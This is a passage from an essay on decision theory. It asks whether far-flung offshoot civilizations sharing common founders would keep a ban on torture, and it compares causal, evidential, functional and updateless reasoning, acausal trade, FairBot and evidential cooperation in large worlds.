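Evidentialists also argue that their theory leads to better results. Two evidentialists who are matched closely enough both keep the ban and get 0, while two causal decision theorists both break it and get 11 – 10 – 10 = –9 each. The usual reply is that some situations reward irrationality, and that each causal decision theorist still did the best it could given what the other was doing. According to the encyclopedia, a causal decision theorist can even agree that it is rational to cultivate a cooperative disposition beforehand. That could matter to the founders, who can still causally influence all their offshoots, but A can no longer affect B.

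Philosophers disagree about whether to treat one's own choice as evidence about another's. Oesterheld cites Bourget and Chalmers's survey of professional philosophers, in which about 30% would take both of Newcomb's boxes, as CDT recommends, and about 20% would take only the opaque one. Specialists in decision theory were especially likely to take both. If founders taught their offshoots the more popular view, the offshoots' choices would be almost perfectly correlated, but the ban would fail because they would all break it for the same reason.

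### A common past

The twins in thought experiments are usually just assumed to be alike, but offshoots are alike because the same founders shaped them. This common cause makes the offshoots' dilemma resemble a case in which acting on a correlation seems foolish.

*Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) describes the smoking lesion problem, set in an imaginary world where smoking doesn't cause cancer. An arterial lesion makes people love smoking and also gives 99% of them a fatal cancer, which only 1% of people without the lesion get. A woman deciding whether to smoke values smoking at $1,000 and not dying of cancer at $1 million. Not smoking would be good news, because it suggests that she has no lesion. But it can't remove a lesion, so she seems to be giving up $1,000 for nothing if she doesn't smoke.

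The founders' temperament could play the role of the lesion in A's case. They may have passed on a temperament that inclines every offshoot to keep the ban, or one that inclines every offshoot to break it. A's restraint would then be evidence that they passed on the first kind, and so that B is inclined to keep the ban too. But the founders' temperament was settled long ago, and A can't change it by giving up cheap labor.

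The philosopher Ellery Eells argued that EDT doesn't in fact recommend giving up smoking. On his account, the lesion must work through something the smoker can notice, such as a craving, or "tickle". Once she knows she has the craving, she has already had the bad news, and smoking adds nothing to it. The *tickle defence* depends on what statisticians call screening off. If *C* is a common cause, *S* a sign of it and *E* another of its effects, then for someone who already knows *C*, the sign is no further evidence:

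$$P(E \mid C \text{ and } S) = P(E \mid C).$$

For example, suppose the founders were either strict or lax. Each offshoot independently has a 90% chance of keeping the ban if the founders were strict and a 10% chance if they were lax. An offshoot with no evidence either way starts at 50–50. If it then keeps the ban, it should become 90% confident that the founders were strict, which gives B an 82% chance of keeping the ban too. If it breaks the ban, B's chance is 18%. The correlation is 0.64, far higher than it needs to be when *b* = 10 and *c* = 1.

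But A might open the founders' archives and find out what they were like. If they were certainly strict, B has a 90% chance of keeping the ban whatever A does. The correlation falls to zero, and EDT now agrees with CDT that A should break it. Most of the effect remains until A is nearly certain:

| A's confidence that the founders were strict | Decision correlation | Correlation × *b* | What EDT recommends |
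|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.64 | 6.4 | Keep the ban |
| 95% | 0.25 | 2.5 | Keep the ban |
| 99% | 0.07 | 0.7 | Break the ban |
| 100% | 0 | 0 | Break the ban |

Even the first row may overstate the strength of the evidence. The 90% and 10% describe how offshoots of each kind generally behave, and most of them may simply have followed their temperament. If A keeps the ban because it has worked through this table, its choice may be only weak evidence of its temperament. Oesterheld makes the same point with a wet lawn, which is no evidence of rain if you know that the sprinkler was on.

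However, the tickle defence assumes a lot of self-knowledge. The encyclopedia cites Paul Horwich's objection that people may know their beliefs and desires without knowing how these produce a decision. According to the same entry, Huttegger (2023) reconciles EDT with CDT in Newcomb's problem by modelling how an agent deliberates, but the two theories can still recommend different choices if the predictor understands the agent's decision-making better than the agent does. An offshoot that has lost its founders' records, or never understood how they designed its institutions, could be in a similar position. Its own decision might then surprise it, and would be evidence about other offshoots with the same design.

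So under evidential decision theory (EDT), ignorance helps the ban. Yudkowsky and Soares criticize EDT because its followers would sometimes pay to avoid learning something. An offshoot that follows EDT could likewise have reason to leave the founders' archives sealed.

News about the other offshoots also weakens this evidence. Oesterheld imagines a game like Hofstadter's in which a postal worker, who is almost never wrong, tells each player that nearly all the others will defect. Each player's own choice then provides hardly any further evidence about the others, so they all have reason to defect. They would have the same reason if he had told them that everyone else was cooperating. Offshoots can receive such news because old light from a distant galaxy keeps arriving after it is too late to reply. The more A learns from that light about B's character, the less evidence A's own choice adds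 about B's. One way to avoid this is to decide on a policy before the news arrives, which requires a different kind of reasoning.

### A common algorithm

Someone can know what shaped a decision without knowing what the decision will be. Suppose the two schoolchildren learned long division from the same teacher. Someone who knows everything about the teacher's methods still has to work out 507 divided by 13, but once they see one child's answer they can be fairly sure of the other's. Likewise, A could know its founders' design and its own inclinations in detail and still not know where its deliberations will end. For an evidentialist, that uncertainty means some correlation between A's conclusion and B's remains even after the tickle defence.

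Yudkowsky and Soares base *functional decision theory* (FDT) on this kind of link. Under FDT, an agent should treat its decision as the output of a mathematical function, a fixed method for choosing an act from beliefs and goals. It should ask which output would lead to the best outcome, given that everything else that depends on the same function would change too. They call this shared dependence *subjunctive dependence* and compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If both work properly, they give the same answer to 6288 + 1048, whoever built them. If both also happen to be pink, that is a coincidence, and painting one green would not change the other's color.

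FDT therefore recommends smoking in the lesion case and cooperating with a twin. The lesion does not compute the smoker's decision, so an FDT agent holds it fixed while comparing her options. A twin computes the same decision by the same method, so she can't hold the twin's answer fixed while varying her own. Yudkowsky offers a test that doesn't presuppose the theory, which is to ask what a causal decision theorist would bind herself to do before the predictor studies her or before the cancer spreads. She would commit to leaving the $1,000 in Newcomb's problem, since that would change the prediction, but she would not commit to avoiding smoking, since that would save no lives.

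Offshoots could inherit both a temperament and a method of reasoning, and the three theories treat these differently:

| What A and B share | CDT | EDT | FDT |
|---|---|---|---|
| A temperament that A can't detect in itself | Break the ban | Keep it if correlation × *b* exceeds *c* | Break it |
| A temperament that A knows it has | Break it | Break it | Break it |
| A method of reasoning whose verdict A doesn't yet know | Break it | Keep it if correlation × *b* exceeds *c* | Keep it if the methods match closely enough |

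For FDT, it doesn't matter whether two offshoots got the same method from common founders. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine humans and aliens who discover arithmetic separately and whose calculators still agree. A common past matters only because it makes two offshoots more likely to use the same method.

After a billion years of drift, it is hard to decide what counts as the same method. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (2020) uses a probability for agents that are similar but not identical. If two players' decisions match 80% of the time, an agent considering cooperation should assume an 80% chance that the other will cooperate too. If the same holds for defecting, the correlation is 0.6, which is enough for A to keep the ban. But the paper takes the 80% as given. To calculate it, A would have to know what B would do if A's method gave a different answer from the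 one it actually gives, which is like asking what would follow if 6288 + 1048 were not 7336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that there is no satisfactory account of such reasoning and call this FDT's main drawback compared with CDT.

FDT also gives A no reason to be generous to everybody. An FDT agent defects against a causal decision theorist, who doesn't share its decision function. Oesterheld holds more generally that when someone acts only for a particular reason, their act isn't evidence about people who don't know or care about that reason. If A keeps the ban solely because of the twin's argument, its choice isn't evidence about offshoots that have never heard the argument or think it's nonsense.

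### Hofstadter's twenty friends

Hofstadter tried the argument out on twenty friends, writing to ask each to choose C (cooperate) or D (defect) without consulting anyone. Each player's choice counted as their move against all nineteen others. In each pairing, two cooperators got $3 each and two defectors got $1 each. If the choices differed, the defector got $5 and the cooperator nothing. Each player would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected.

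He expected most of them to cooperate. Fourteen defected and six cooperated, so the defectors got $43 each and the cooperators $15. Several of the defectors gave the dominance argument. Sidney Nagel lost sleep over his choice, but concluded that since he couldn't affect what the others chose, he might as well treat their choices as already fixed.

Hofstadter reports the reasons of three cooperators, and none used his argument. Dan Dennett said he would feel better about a smaller sum gained by cooperating than a larger one gained by defecting. Charles Brenner didn't want an international journal to print that he was a defector. Chris Morgan tossed a coin. Among offshoots, Dennett's motive would be a form of conviction. Brenner's would disappear, because no other offshoot would ever find out that it had defected. An offshoot that tossed a coin, as Morgan did, would get no evidence about how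 another's coin landed.

The trial shows that intelligent people who know they are all in the same position won't necessarily treat their own choice as evidence about the others' choices, but it doesn't show that they would be wrong to do so. It was a single round among Hofstadter's friends, and he later wished his letter had stressed how rational all the players were.

Defecting may also have been the right choice for some players under EDT. Suppose a player thought that each of the others had the same chance *m* of matching her choice, whichever it was. Cooperating would bring her an average of 3*m* dollars per opponent, and defecting 5(1 – *m*) + *m*. Cooperating is better only if *m* is above 5/7, or about 71%, which is much higher than the 55% needed in the example with *b* = 10 and *c* = 1. A player who accepted the argument but thought the others only 65% likely to match her should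 have defected. We can't tell from the 14–6 split how many players rejected the reasoning and how many doubted the resemblance.

One defector, Scott Buresh, came close to Hofstadter's view. He assumed that everyone else was going through the same mental process as he was. Since he felt like cooperating about a third of the time, he inferred that about a third of the players would cooperate, which was almost exactly right. He then worked out that he would earn about three times as much by defecting against such a group, and defected. He had used his inclinations as evidence about the others, much as the tickle defence suggests, and after that his choice seemed to give him no further evidence. Hofstadter objected that people who calculate like this should allow for the others doing the same calculation. Buresh hadn't, and he was angry to hear that most of the others had defected too.

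## Updateless commitments and agreements by prediction

An offshoot that treats its own choice as evidence has reason to stay ignorant, because learning facts about the founders or the other offshoots can remove the correlation it relies on. An offshoot that uses *updateless reasoning* avoids this problem because it keeps following the policy that looked best before it learned its own position.

### Counterfactual mugging

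*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) gives the standard example. Omega, an honest and very reliable predictor, tosses a fair coin. If it lands tails, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands heads, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid on tails. After the toss, Omega explains all this and tells you that the coin landed tails.

Paying gains you nothing. Nesov rules out the obvious excuses for doing it anyway: you will never meet Omega again, and even if there are parallel worlds, the coin landed tails in almost all of them. But someone who didn't yet know how the coin would land would want to be a person who pays, since that is worth

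$$0.5 \times (-\$100) + 0.5 \times \$10{,}000 = \$4{,}950$$

on average, while refusing is worth nothing. According to LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry on the forum where much of this theory began, causal and evidential decision theory (CDT and EDT) both see the value of agreeing beforehand and both refuse once Omega asks. EDT cooperates with a twin because cooperating is good news about the twin. Someone who already knows that the coin landed tails has no such news to hope for.

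Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, proposed a decision theory that pays Omega. Dai asks the reader to imagine being a decision algorithm that has its own source code and a record of everything it has observed. Its choice has consequences wherever the same calculation, or a logically equivalent one, is run, including inside Omega's prediction. The algorithm still considers possibilities that its observations seem to rule out, unless its output makes no difference to them.

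McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, describes a version that chooses a whole policy at once. A policy *f* assigns an act to every observation the agent might make, and its expected utility is

$$EU(f) = \sum_E M(f,E)\,U(E),$$

where *E* is a possible history of the world, *U*(*E*) is its value to the agent, and *M*(*f*, *E*) is how likely that history is if the agent follows *f*. The agent finds the best policy before looking at any observation. When an observation arrives, the agent does what the policy prescribes for it, with no need to calculate anything again.

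### An offshoot that gets the rich region

Suppose offshoots A and B leave for two regions, and breaking the ban pays in only one of them. In the rich region it brings something worth 11. In the poor region it brings nothing. As before, each offshoot counts a violation anywhere as a loss of 10. When they leave, each is equally likely to end up in the rich region, and both follow the same policy. These are the results for A:

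| Policy | A gets the rich region | A gets the poor region | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always keep the ban | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Break it only in the rich region | +1 | –10 | –4.5 |
| Break it only in the poor region | –10 | –10 | –10 |
| Always break it | –9 | –20 | –14.5 |

A then arrives and finds that its region is the rich one. B will keep the ban whatever A does, because B has nothing to gain by breaking it, so A's restraint is not evidence of any outcome A wants. Under both CDT and EDT, A should break the ban and take its gain of 1. An updateless A keeps the ban, because always keeping it was the best policy before A knew which region it would land in.

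The same numbers apply to news from a distant galaxy. Suppose both regions are rich, and A sees from old light that B has kept the ban, while B will never see A. If each offshoot was equally likely to be the one that sees the other, a policy of breaking the ban after seeing the other keep it also averages –4.5. An updateless offshoot therefore has no reason to avoid such news. It can also open the founders' archives, provided its link with B comes from a shared method of reasoning. A shared temperament is still irrelevant in Dai's theory, where only the consequences of the algorithm's output matter.

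A's case differs from that of Omega's victim because nobody collects the $10,000, whereas a large civilization's many offshoots, in rich and poor regions alike, are all real. If 500 offshoots are in A's position, A's restraint is evidence about the other 499, and an average correlation of just over 0.0002 is enough for ordinary EDT to recommend keeping the ban. An offshoot needs updateless reasoning mainly when it learns something that sets it apart from nearly all the others, such as an unusually profitable way to break the ban.

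### Why honor the policy later?

DiGiovanni doubts that a later self has any reason to follow a policy that is no longer best from its perspective. He discusses a similar puzzle, in which a driver will rescue a stranded traveler only if the driver predicts that the traveler will pay on reaching a cash machine. The traveler has reason to commit to paying while stranded in the desert, but would be better off keeping the money once safe at the cash machine. DiGiovanni thinks the traveler simply has different incentives at these two points, and he sees no independent reason why one's choices must be consistent over time. He says that he cares about the real world, and that it would be a mistake to act as if he also cared about worlds that don't exist.

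He also questions Dai's starting point, which is to identify with an algorithm rather than with one particular thing that runs it. That is a substantial claim about what one is. A's citizens might well reply that they are a society in a certain galaxy, not a calculation that also occurs in B.

In a symmetrical version of the mugging, Omega asks for $100 whichever way the coin lands, then pays $10,000 to anyone who would have paid on the other result. People who pay get $9,900 for certain, and people who refuse get nothing. The payers' gain is real, so caring only about the real world doesn't justify being someone who refuses. DiGiovanni can accept this because he already grants that committing in advance is worthwhile, but he denies that the commitment gives people a reason to pay if they are still free to refuse.

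The founders could respond by building a restraint into each offshoot so that none is free to refuse. The restraint works causally, so even founders who accept CDT could see the point of installing it. It needs no correlation between offshoots, and it fails when someone removes it. With an endorsed policy, an offshoot can break the ban at any time but considers doing so and decides against it. That policy fails when the offshoot no longer finds the argument convincing.

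The two can look identical from the outside, and Armstrong lists both as ways to commit a future self. A person can leave money in escrow, have themselves tied to the mast as Ulysses did, or rewire their own motives. They can also just decide they would prefer to be consistent and make the effort. Only this last method depends on the later self agreeing, and it is the one DiGiovanni's objection calls into question.

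### Armstrong's common ancestor

Armstrong developed *anthropic decision theory* for agents who can't tell which of several copies they are. In his main example, Sleeping Beauty goes to sleep on Sunday and wakes either on Monday only or on both Monday and Tuesday. If she wakes twice, a drug makes her forget the first waking before the second. On Sunday she can commit both her later selves to a plan, but on Monday she can't commit her Tuesday self, who won't remember the commitment.

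The founders are in Sunday's position because they can commit all their offshoots, while no offshoot can commit another. This is why Armstrong's common ancestor would want every descendant to be disposed to cooperate.

No compulsion is necessary if the descendants share the right belief. Armstrong defines a *linking* between two agents as a restriction on the joint decisions they could reach. A linking is *self-confirming* if believing it will lead both agents to decisions that make it true.

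In the dilemma where an offshoot gains a net 1 by breaking the ban and the other offshoot loses 10, suppose A and B both believe that they will choose alike. Each then expects 0 from keeping the ban and 1 – 10 = –9 from breaking it, so both keep it and the belief is true. If they both believe that they will choose differently, each expects –10 from keeping the ban and +1 from breaking it, so both break it and the belief is false.

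An agent that follows anthropic decision theory adopts a self-confirming linking with any agent that would do the same, and then does whatever is best given that linking. Armstrong notes that CDT can also be seen as accepting a self-confirming linking, namely that the other agent will act as if the two decisions were independent. Two offshoots that believe this both break the ban, so their belief is confirmed even though the outcome is bad. A needs a reason to think that B has adopted the cooperative linking, and the best one available is that the same founders taught it to both.

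The agents don't have to be identical. Suppose breaking the ban brings a net gain of 1 in half of all regions and 12 in the rest, and no offshoot knows which kind of region another has. The belief that everyone will choose alike is then false, because an offshoot that could gain 12 would break the ban even if every other offshoot broke it too. But the belief that any two offshoots that would gain only 1 will choose alike is self-confirming. Such an offshoot expects –9 from breaking the ban and –5 from keeping it, since there is an even chance that the other offshoot would gain 12 and so breaks it. Armstrong makes the same point with two gamblers who may value a betting coupon slightly differently. He adds that the theory is incomplete for unlike agents without an agreed way to divide the gains.

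### When the offshoot's values change

For Armstrong, a commitment no longer binds an agent who has forgotten it or has different preferences. Forgetting may matter less than it seems, because he also assumes that how a decision problem arose is irrelevant to solving it. If Sleeping Beauty still knows her options, the payoffs and the probabilities, she has no reason to pay to recover her memories of Sunday. Armstrong applies this to copies that never had an earlier self, who can decide as though an original had existed and made plans for them. Similarly, an offshoot that lost its records could work out what its founders would have wanted, as long as it understood its own situation.

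A bigger problem is that profiteers' preferences differ from the founders'. A profiteer in A wants cheap labor in A, but founders who cared equally about all their offshoots would not have wanted A's profits more than B's. The principle about commitments therefore doesn't cover profiteers, even before their values drift.

For selfish agents, Armstrong adds the principle that if two situations offer the same possible linked decisions, with the same payoffs for each agent, the agents should make the same decisions in both. A pair of profiteers should then act like a pair with shared goals that faces the same payoffs. He admits that a causal decision theorist could object that this builds in an evidential answer. He suggests treating the principle as a deal that every selfish agent would like everyone to follow. But an offshoot still has to be willing to keep the deal when it could do better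 by breaking it.

Drift makes this worse. Let *s* be the loss that A assigns to each violation, and go back to the rich and poor regions. By A's present values, the policy of breaking the ban only in the rich region is worth

$$0.5(11 - s) + 0.5(-s) = 5.5 - s$$

on average. With *s* at 10, this is the –4.5 in the table. If A comes to mind suffering half as much, so that *s* is 5, it becomes +0.5. A can ignore everything it has learned about its own region and still conclude that it should break the ban. Updateless reasoning protects a policy against new information. It doesn't protect it against new values unless the offshoot goes on using the old ones.

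### From whose prior, and whose values?

Even the probabilities assigned to facts depend on the choice of starting point. *Counterfactual Mugging v. Subjective Probability* examines where the 0.5 in the mugging calculation comes from. It is the probability for someone who hasn't yet heard the result of the toss. An offshoot could fix its probabilities at many different moments.

Let *t* be the chance that A will get the rich region. A policy of breaking the ban only in the rich region is worth *t* – 10(1 – *t*) to A, which is positive whenever *t* is above 10/11, or about 91%. Suppose A's astronomers estimated before departure that A had a 95% chance of getting the rich region. An updateless A that starts from their estimate will adopt this policy, because it is worth +0.45 to A, even though it is worth –9.45 to B. Founders who cared equally about both would reject the policy at any value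 of *t*, since one offshoot gains 1 from each violation and the other loses 10.

An offshoot that reasons from the founders' position is more likely to keep the ban than one that reasons from some later date, when it already knew it was probably lucky. But it is hard to say why it should reason from exactly that position. It could also reason from before the founders existed, and choose a policy for every civilization that might have arisen.

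Choosing a policy from further back brings in stranger possibilities. A commenter on Nesov's post imagines No-mega, who gives $10,000 to people who would *not* have paid Omega. If the chance of meeting No-mega instead of Omega is *p*, paying is the better policy only when 4,950(1 – *p*) is more than 10,000*p*, which requires *p* to be below about 33%. The victim of the original mugging can easily dismiss No-mega because they have already met Omega. But an offshoot choosing a policy for all possible histories can't dismiss those that would reward breaking the ban, and it has very little evidence for estimating how likely they are.

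A comment under Dai's post suggests the rule "do what my creator would want me to do", which would settle both the prior and the values. The agent imagines that its creator had unlimited time to write down the best response to every possible input, and then looks up the entry for its own case. An agent that followed this rule would pay Omega. Another commenter named the rule "pass the buck" decision theory.

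The rule supports the ban only because the offshoots have the same creator. In another example from the comments, two rival designers each enter a machine in a single prisoner's dilemma, with its code hidden from the other. If defecting is rational for the designers, each would want their machine to defect, and obedient machines would do so. Founders who care about all their offshoots would instead want them all to cooperate.

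But why should an offshoot with new values do what its creators wanted? *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as commitment* treats recommendations like these as following from a consideration outside decision theory, something like cooperating with one's past self. Many people feel they owe something to their past selves. An offshoot might feel the same about its founders, which would give it a reason to keep the ban that doesn't come from its present goals. If it feels no such obligation, its founders' wishes alone give it no reason to keep the ban.

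### Abstract commitments and concrete choices

An offshoot might try to avoid these problems by committing itself before it knows which temptations it will face. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds*, a list of replies to common objections, relies on this idea. Distant agents have very different options, so it is hard to see which of their acts correspond. But they could all face the same abstract choice of whether to commit to benefiting the combined values of everyone who cooperates in this way. If such a commitment is possible, and the agents are similarly placed when they consider it, one agent's commitment is evidence that the others make it too, however much their later options differ.

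A commenter on the post is not convinced, because intending to do something doesn't make one's future self do it. Suppose the future self can choose an act that is good for many other values and bad for its own. The commenter doesn't think that choosing it would make it true that the earlier self was committed, and so that others like the earlier self were too. The later choice is more plausibly evidence about agents who face the same concrete situation. The future self knows how it is really deciding, and this knowledge screens off any connection with the earlier, more abstract choice.

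The case for cooperating depends heavily on how many agents the choice is evidence about. Suppose 10,000 other offshoots considered the abstract commitment, and A's decision had a correlation of 0.01 with each of theirs. These correlations sum to 100, so if avoiding each violation is worth 10 to A, the commitment looked worth 1,000. A million years later, A finds a way to profit by breaking the ban that only five other offshoots have found. If A's correlation with each of them is also 0.01, the sum is 0.05. Keeping the ban is now worth 0.5 to A, but A would gain 1 by breaking it, so under EDT A should break it.

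The commenter accepts that people can nudge their future selves in cruder ways, such as by spending time among people with other values. But these nudges may be much weaker than a full commitment, and the more specific they are, the fewer distant agents face the same choice. The commenter would also be wary of changing values irreversibly because of such a complicated argument.

Those who favor early commitment can reply that the drop from 1,000 to 0.5 is why an agent should commit itself while its choice is still evidence about many others. *Evidential Cooperation in Large Worlds* makes a similar case for not waiting. It also warns against a superficial effort, which would be evidence that others make only a superficial effort too. This reply works if A can bind itself by rewiring its motives so that it can no longer break the ban, because then the later choice never arises. If A only resolves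 to keep the ban, it still faces that choice, and the commenter's objection stands.

The ban has an advantage over a promise to serve everyone's combined values, because "do not torture" requires much the same conduct in every region. The commitment A made a million years ago and its present choice concern the same kind of act. This makes it more plausible that offshoots with different opportunities face the same decision, but it doesn't prove that they make it in the same way.

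### Agreement by prediction

In all these arguments, A's choice is evidence about B because the two are alike. *Acausal trade* in the usual sense depends instead on prediction. Each agent works out what the other will do and cooperates only if the other does. According to LessWrong's entry on the subject, the agents need not be similar or share goals. An archivist, which cares about distant libraries and not about suffering, could obey the ban because it predicts that an abolitionist will maintain a library for it on that condition. Offshoots also have an advantage over strangers because they know from their shared history that the others at least set out.

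One side might plan to cheat at the last moment. According to an argument on LessWrong, a good enough predictor would have foreseen this and would not have cooperated, so planning to cheat doesn't help. The agents therefore need to know a lot about each other. An agent that trades by prediction wants to learn as much as it can, whereas an evidentialist may have reason to stay ignorant.

Moshe Tennenholtz's 2004 paper *Program equilibrium* gives the clearest model of this. Players submit computer programs that can read each other's text before acting. Suppose both offshoots submit a program that keeps the ban if the other program's text is identical to its own and breaks it otherwise. Both then keep the ban. If A switches to any other program, B's program breaks the ban and A gets at best –9 instead of 0, so neither offshoot has a reason to switch. But even a harmless difference between the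 programs, such as a corrected spelling mistake, makes both break the ban.

*Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) removes this weakness with a program called FairBot, which cooperates if it finds a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it, and otherwise defects. Two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each needs a proof about the other first. This follows from Löb's theorem, a result in mathematical logic, which states that if a suitable formal system can prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true", it can prove *P* itself.

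Let A and B each run a version of FairBot, with different text but the same rule, and let *P* be "A and B both keep the ban". The run goes like this:

1. Suppose *P* is provable. Then there is a proof that B keeps the ban.
2. A's program keeps the ban if there is such a proof, so A keeps it.
3. In the same way, there is a proof that A keeps the ban, so B keeps it.
4. Steps 1 to 3 use only the text of the two programs, so the formal system can go through them too. It can therefore prove "if *P* is provable, then *P* is true".
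5. By Löb's theorem, *P* is provable.
6. A's search finds a proof that B keeps the ban, and B's search finds a proof that A does. Both keep it.

Assuming the formal system proves only truths, FairBot finds no proof of cooperation against a program that always breaks the ban, so it breaks the ban too. Its conduct therefore depends on what the other program would do. FairBot is an idealization, since an actual offshoot would have to stop searching at some point. If it stopped too soon, it would miss a proof of cooperation and break the ban needlessly.

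FairBot also keeps the ban with a partner that would keep it unconditionally, but a more self-interested program might not. Barasz and colleagues describe PrudentBot, which cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates with everybody. An abolitionist offshoot, which opposes suffering everywhere, is much like the program that always cooperates, because it would keep the ban no matter what anyone else did. A profiteer that reasoned like PrudentBot would see that the abolitionist would keep the ban even if the profiteer broke it.

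### What the founding code is worth later

When offshoots separate, each could take a complete copy of the other's founding code. This makes most sense if they are governed by software, or by rules precise enough to run as software. A civilization is also smaller and easier to understand at its founding than it will be later, so A could study B's beginnings carefully even if it could never understand what B became.

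B can read only A's *founding* code. Suppose both offshoots begin with FairBot's rule and each proves that the other will keep the ban. If A's leaders delete the rule a million years later, B can't see the change. B keeps the ban because of a proof about a program that A no longer runs, and A gains by cheating. To prevent this, B would have to foresee the deletion from A's founding code, but whether A deletes the rule may depend on discoveries, wars and accidents in a region that B can't observe. B might estimate how often offshoots like A lose the rule, but that estimate would be the same whether or not A loses it.

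As an invented example of how quickly the code's value could decline, suppose an offshoot revises its code once a century, each revision has a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing the rule, and an offshoot that loses it always breaks the ban. Let *v* be the chance that B still has the rule and *a* the chance that B correctly predicts A's conduct, whichever choice A makes. A's decision correlation with B is then *v*(2*a* – 1). With violations at 10 and a net gain of 1, this correlation has to be above 0.1.

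If B's forecasts were perfect, *v* would have to be above 0.1, and A would have reason to keep the ban for about 23,000 revisions, or 2.3 million years, which is less time than light takes to arrive from NGC 300. If the forecasts were right 60% of the time, *v* would have to be above 0.5, and A would have reason to keep the ban for only about 690,000 years. Even with perfect forecasts, the agreement would last a billion years only if the chance of losing the rule were below about 1 in 4 million per revision.

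Very careful offshoots might achieve that. The founding code could accept a revision only after proving that the new version would keep the rule. But Gödel showed that a consistent formal system of this kind can't prove its own consistency, so an offshoot can't simply prove that whatever its equally powerful successors prove will be true. Code that can never drop the rule is also a restraint that the founders built in, so the agreement would last because nobody could leave it.

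The founders could also fix much less by giving every offshoot the same small program for deciding what the ban requires and leaving everything else open to revision. The program would give the same verdict in every galaxy for the same case. B would then have to predict only whether A still obeyed the program, rather than everything about A. But after a billion years of revisions, A might still run the program and ignore its verdict.

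## Evidential cooperation in large worlds

An agreement that depends on prediction weakens as the offshoots lose track of one another. Evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL) doesn't require them to keep track. It relies on an agent's compromise being evidence that similar reasoners compromise too. Oesterheld developed the idea in 2017 under the name "multiverse-wide superrationality", where "multiverse" means any universe with enough agents, including a single infinite one. The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) did some of the later research, but ECL is not currently one of its priorities, according to CLR's *Overview* of the literature.

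The argument has five premises and a conclusion:

1. The universe is so large that it contains very many civilizations that can never interact.
2. Some of them reason about problems like this one in similar ways, so what one decides is evidence about what the others decide.
3. These civilizations have different values, and they care what happens in one another's regions.
4. Each can sometimes do a lot for the others' values at little cost to its own, so all of them do better if they all help than if none does.
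5. A rational agent considers what its choice indicates about other agents' choices, as well as what it causes.
6. So each should help the others' values whenever it can do so cheaply enough.

Oesterheld gives the example of someone who cares only about reducing involuntary suffering and lives where little of it is left. She can either reduce it slightly further, which is worth 1 to her, or build a happy, inventive society, which is worth 100 to distant reasoners who care about other things. Elsewhere, someone who cares mainly about art lives in a world that already has plenty of it, and where she could easily reduce the suffering caused by wars, loneliness and blood sports. If the two think alike and the first builds the happy society, she has reason to expect the second to reduce that suffering.

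### Offshoots compared with strangers

Oesterheld wrote about civilizations with no common history. Offshoots satisfy some of his premises more easily than those civilizations do, and others less easily.

Nobody has found another civilization, so he has to argue for premise 1 from cosmology. An offshoot, by contrast, can consult its founders' records, which would at least list the early departures. But the number of offshoots is limited. One in each galaxy that Ord counts as affectable would make 20 billion, whereas the number of unrelated civilizations could be infinite. Premise 2 is also easier to support for offshoots, at least until their thinking diverges, because they inherited their way of reasoning from the same founders.

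Common descent supports one half of premise 3 by making offshoots more likely to care about each other's regions and to know what each other wants. To guess at strangers' values, Oesterheld has to rely on evolutionary psychology and the study of cultural evolution. But common descent weakens the other half by making offshoots less likely to have different values, and without some difference there is nothing to trade. Oesterheld expects strangers to differ, since agents can share a decision theory without sharing goals. Yudkowsky and the writer Brian Tomasik, for instance, both think non-causal considerations matter, yet have very different values. Newly separated offshoots may all want the same things and have no use for ECL. It starts to matter for the ban once their values diverge, or if they are profiteers, whose identically worded values conflict because "here" refers to a different place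 for each. Premise 4 is also harder for offshoots, since two with the same goals and tools can't offer each other much.

Common descent makes the biggest difference to premise 5. Oesterheld points out that a causal decision theorist who is about to be copied should commit beforehand to cooperating, because she can then still affect every copy. Like Armstrong's common ancestor, founders who accept causal decision theory (CDT) have the same reason to raise offshoots that will cooperate with one another. This reason doesn't extend to cooperation with strangers, whom the founders never shaped. Oesterheld therefore thinks CDT can support only a limited version of ECL. It would cover copies made after the commitment, which could be very numerous if the many-worlds interpretation of quantum mechanics is right and the universe keeps splitting into branches.

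Someone who doubts premise 5 might still act on it. Treutlein mentions that there may be a wager in favor of ECL for anyone who gives evidential decision theory (EDT) any credence at all. Suppose A thinks EDT is only 1% likely to be right, but that keeping the ban is worth 1,000 if it is. Keeping the ban is then worth 10 in expectation and requires giving up 1. Anyone uneasy about acting on a theory they consider 99% likely to be false will want a better argument.

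### Helping those who can't help back

ECL gives people a reason to cooperate with those who can't return a favor, whom they usually leave out of their bargains. In one of Oesterheld's games, six players who think alike sit in a circle, and each can either give $5 to the next player or take $2. No one can repay the person who helped them. But a player who gives has reason to think that the previous player is giving too, and so expects $5 instead of $2. Tit-for-tat could also sustain giving over many rounds, but one careless player would break the chain. Cooperation through correlation doesn't depend on a chain, because each player only needs the previous one to reason as they do.

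More generally, suppose *n* offshoots all choose alike. Each can either produce a benefit *b*ₒwn for itself or give a benefit *b*ₒther to *k* others picked at random. If they all give, there are *nk* gifts among *n* offshoots, so each expects to receive *k*. Giving is better whenever

$$k\,b_{\text{other}} > b_{\text{own}}.$$

With *k* = 1, an offshoot should help a random stranger whenever it can do more for the stranger's values than for its own.

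Suppose an archivist wants the founders' library preserved everywhere and doesn't mind suffering. It could keep the ban for the sake of an abolitionist whose barren region has no room for a library, but it would get nothing from this abolitionist in return. Other abolitionists do have room, and they too must decide whether to help a value system when some of its holders have nothing to offer. If the archivist refuses to help without a return, it should expect many of them to refuse as well, leaving fewer libraries.

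Whether players should cooperate can depend on whether they know their positions. Oesterheld also considers a long line of players, each of whom can give $5 to the next player or take $2. If they don't know their places, they should give, because each almost certainly has someone in front who reasons the same way. If they do know, the first player takes the $2 because nobody is in front to give them anything. The second player foresees this and also takes the $2, and the same reasoning applies to everyone after them. Updateless players would still give, since that was the best policy before they learned their places.

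Offshoots know a lot about their places in line. An archivist that learned that every other region already had a permanent library would be first, because nobody could do anything more for it. Unless it was updateless, it would have no further reason to keep the ban.

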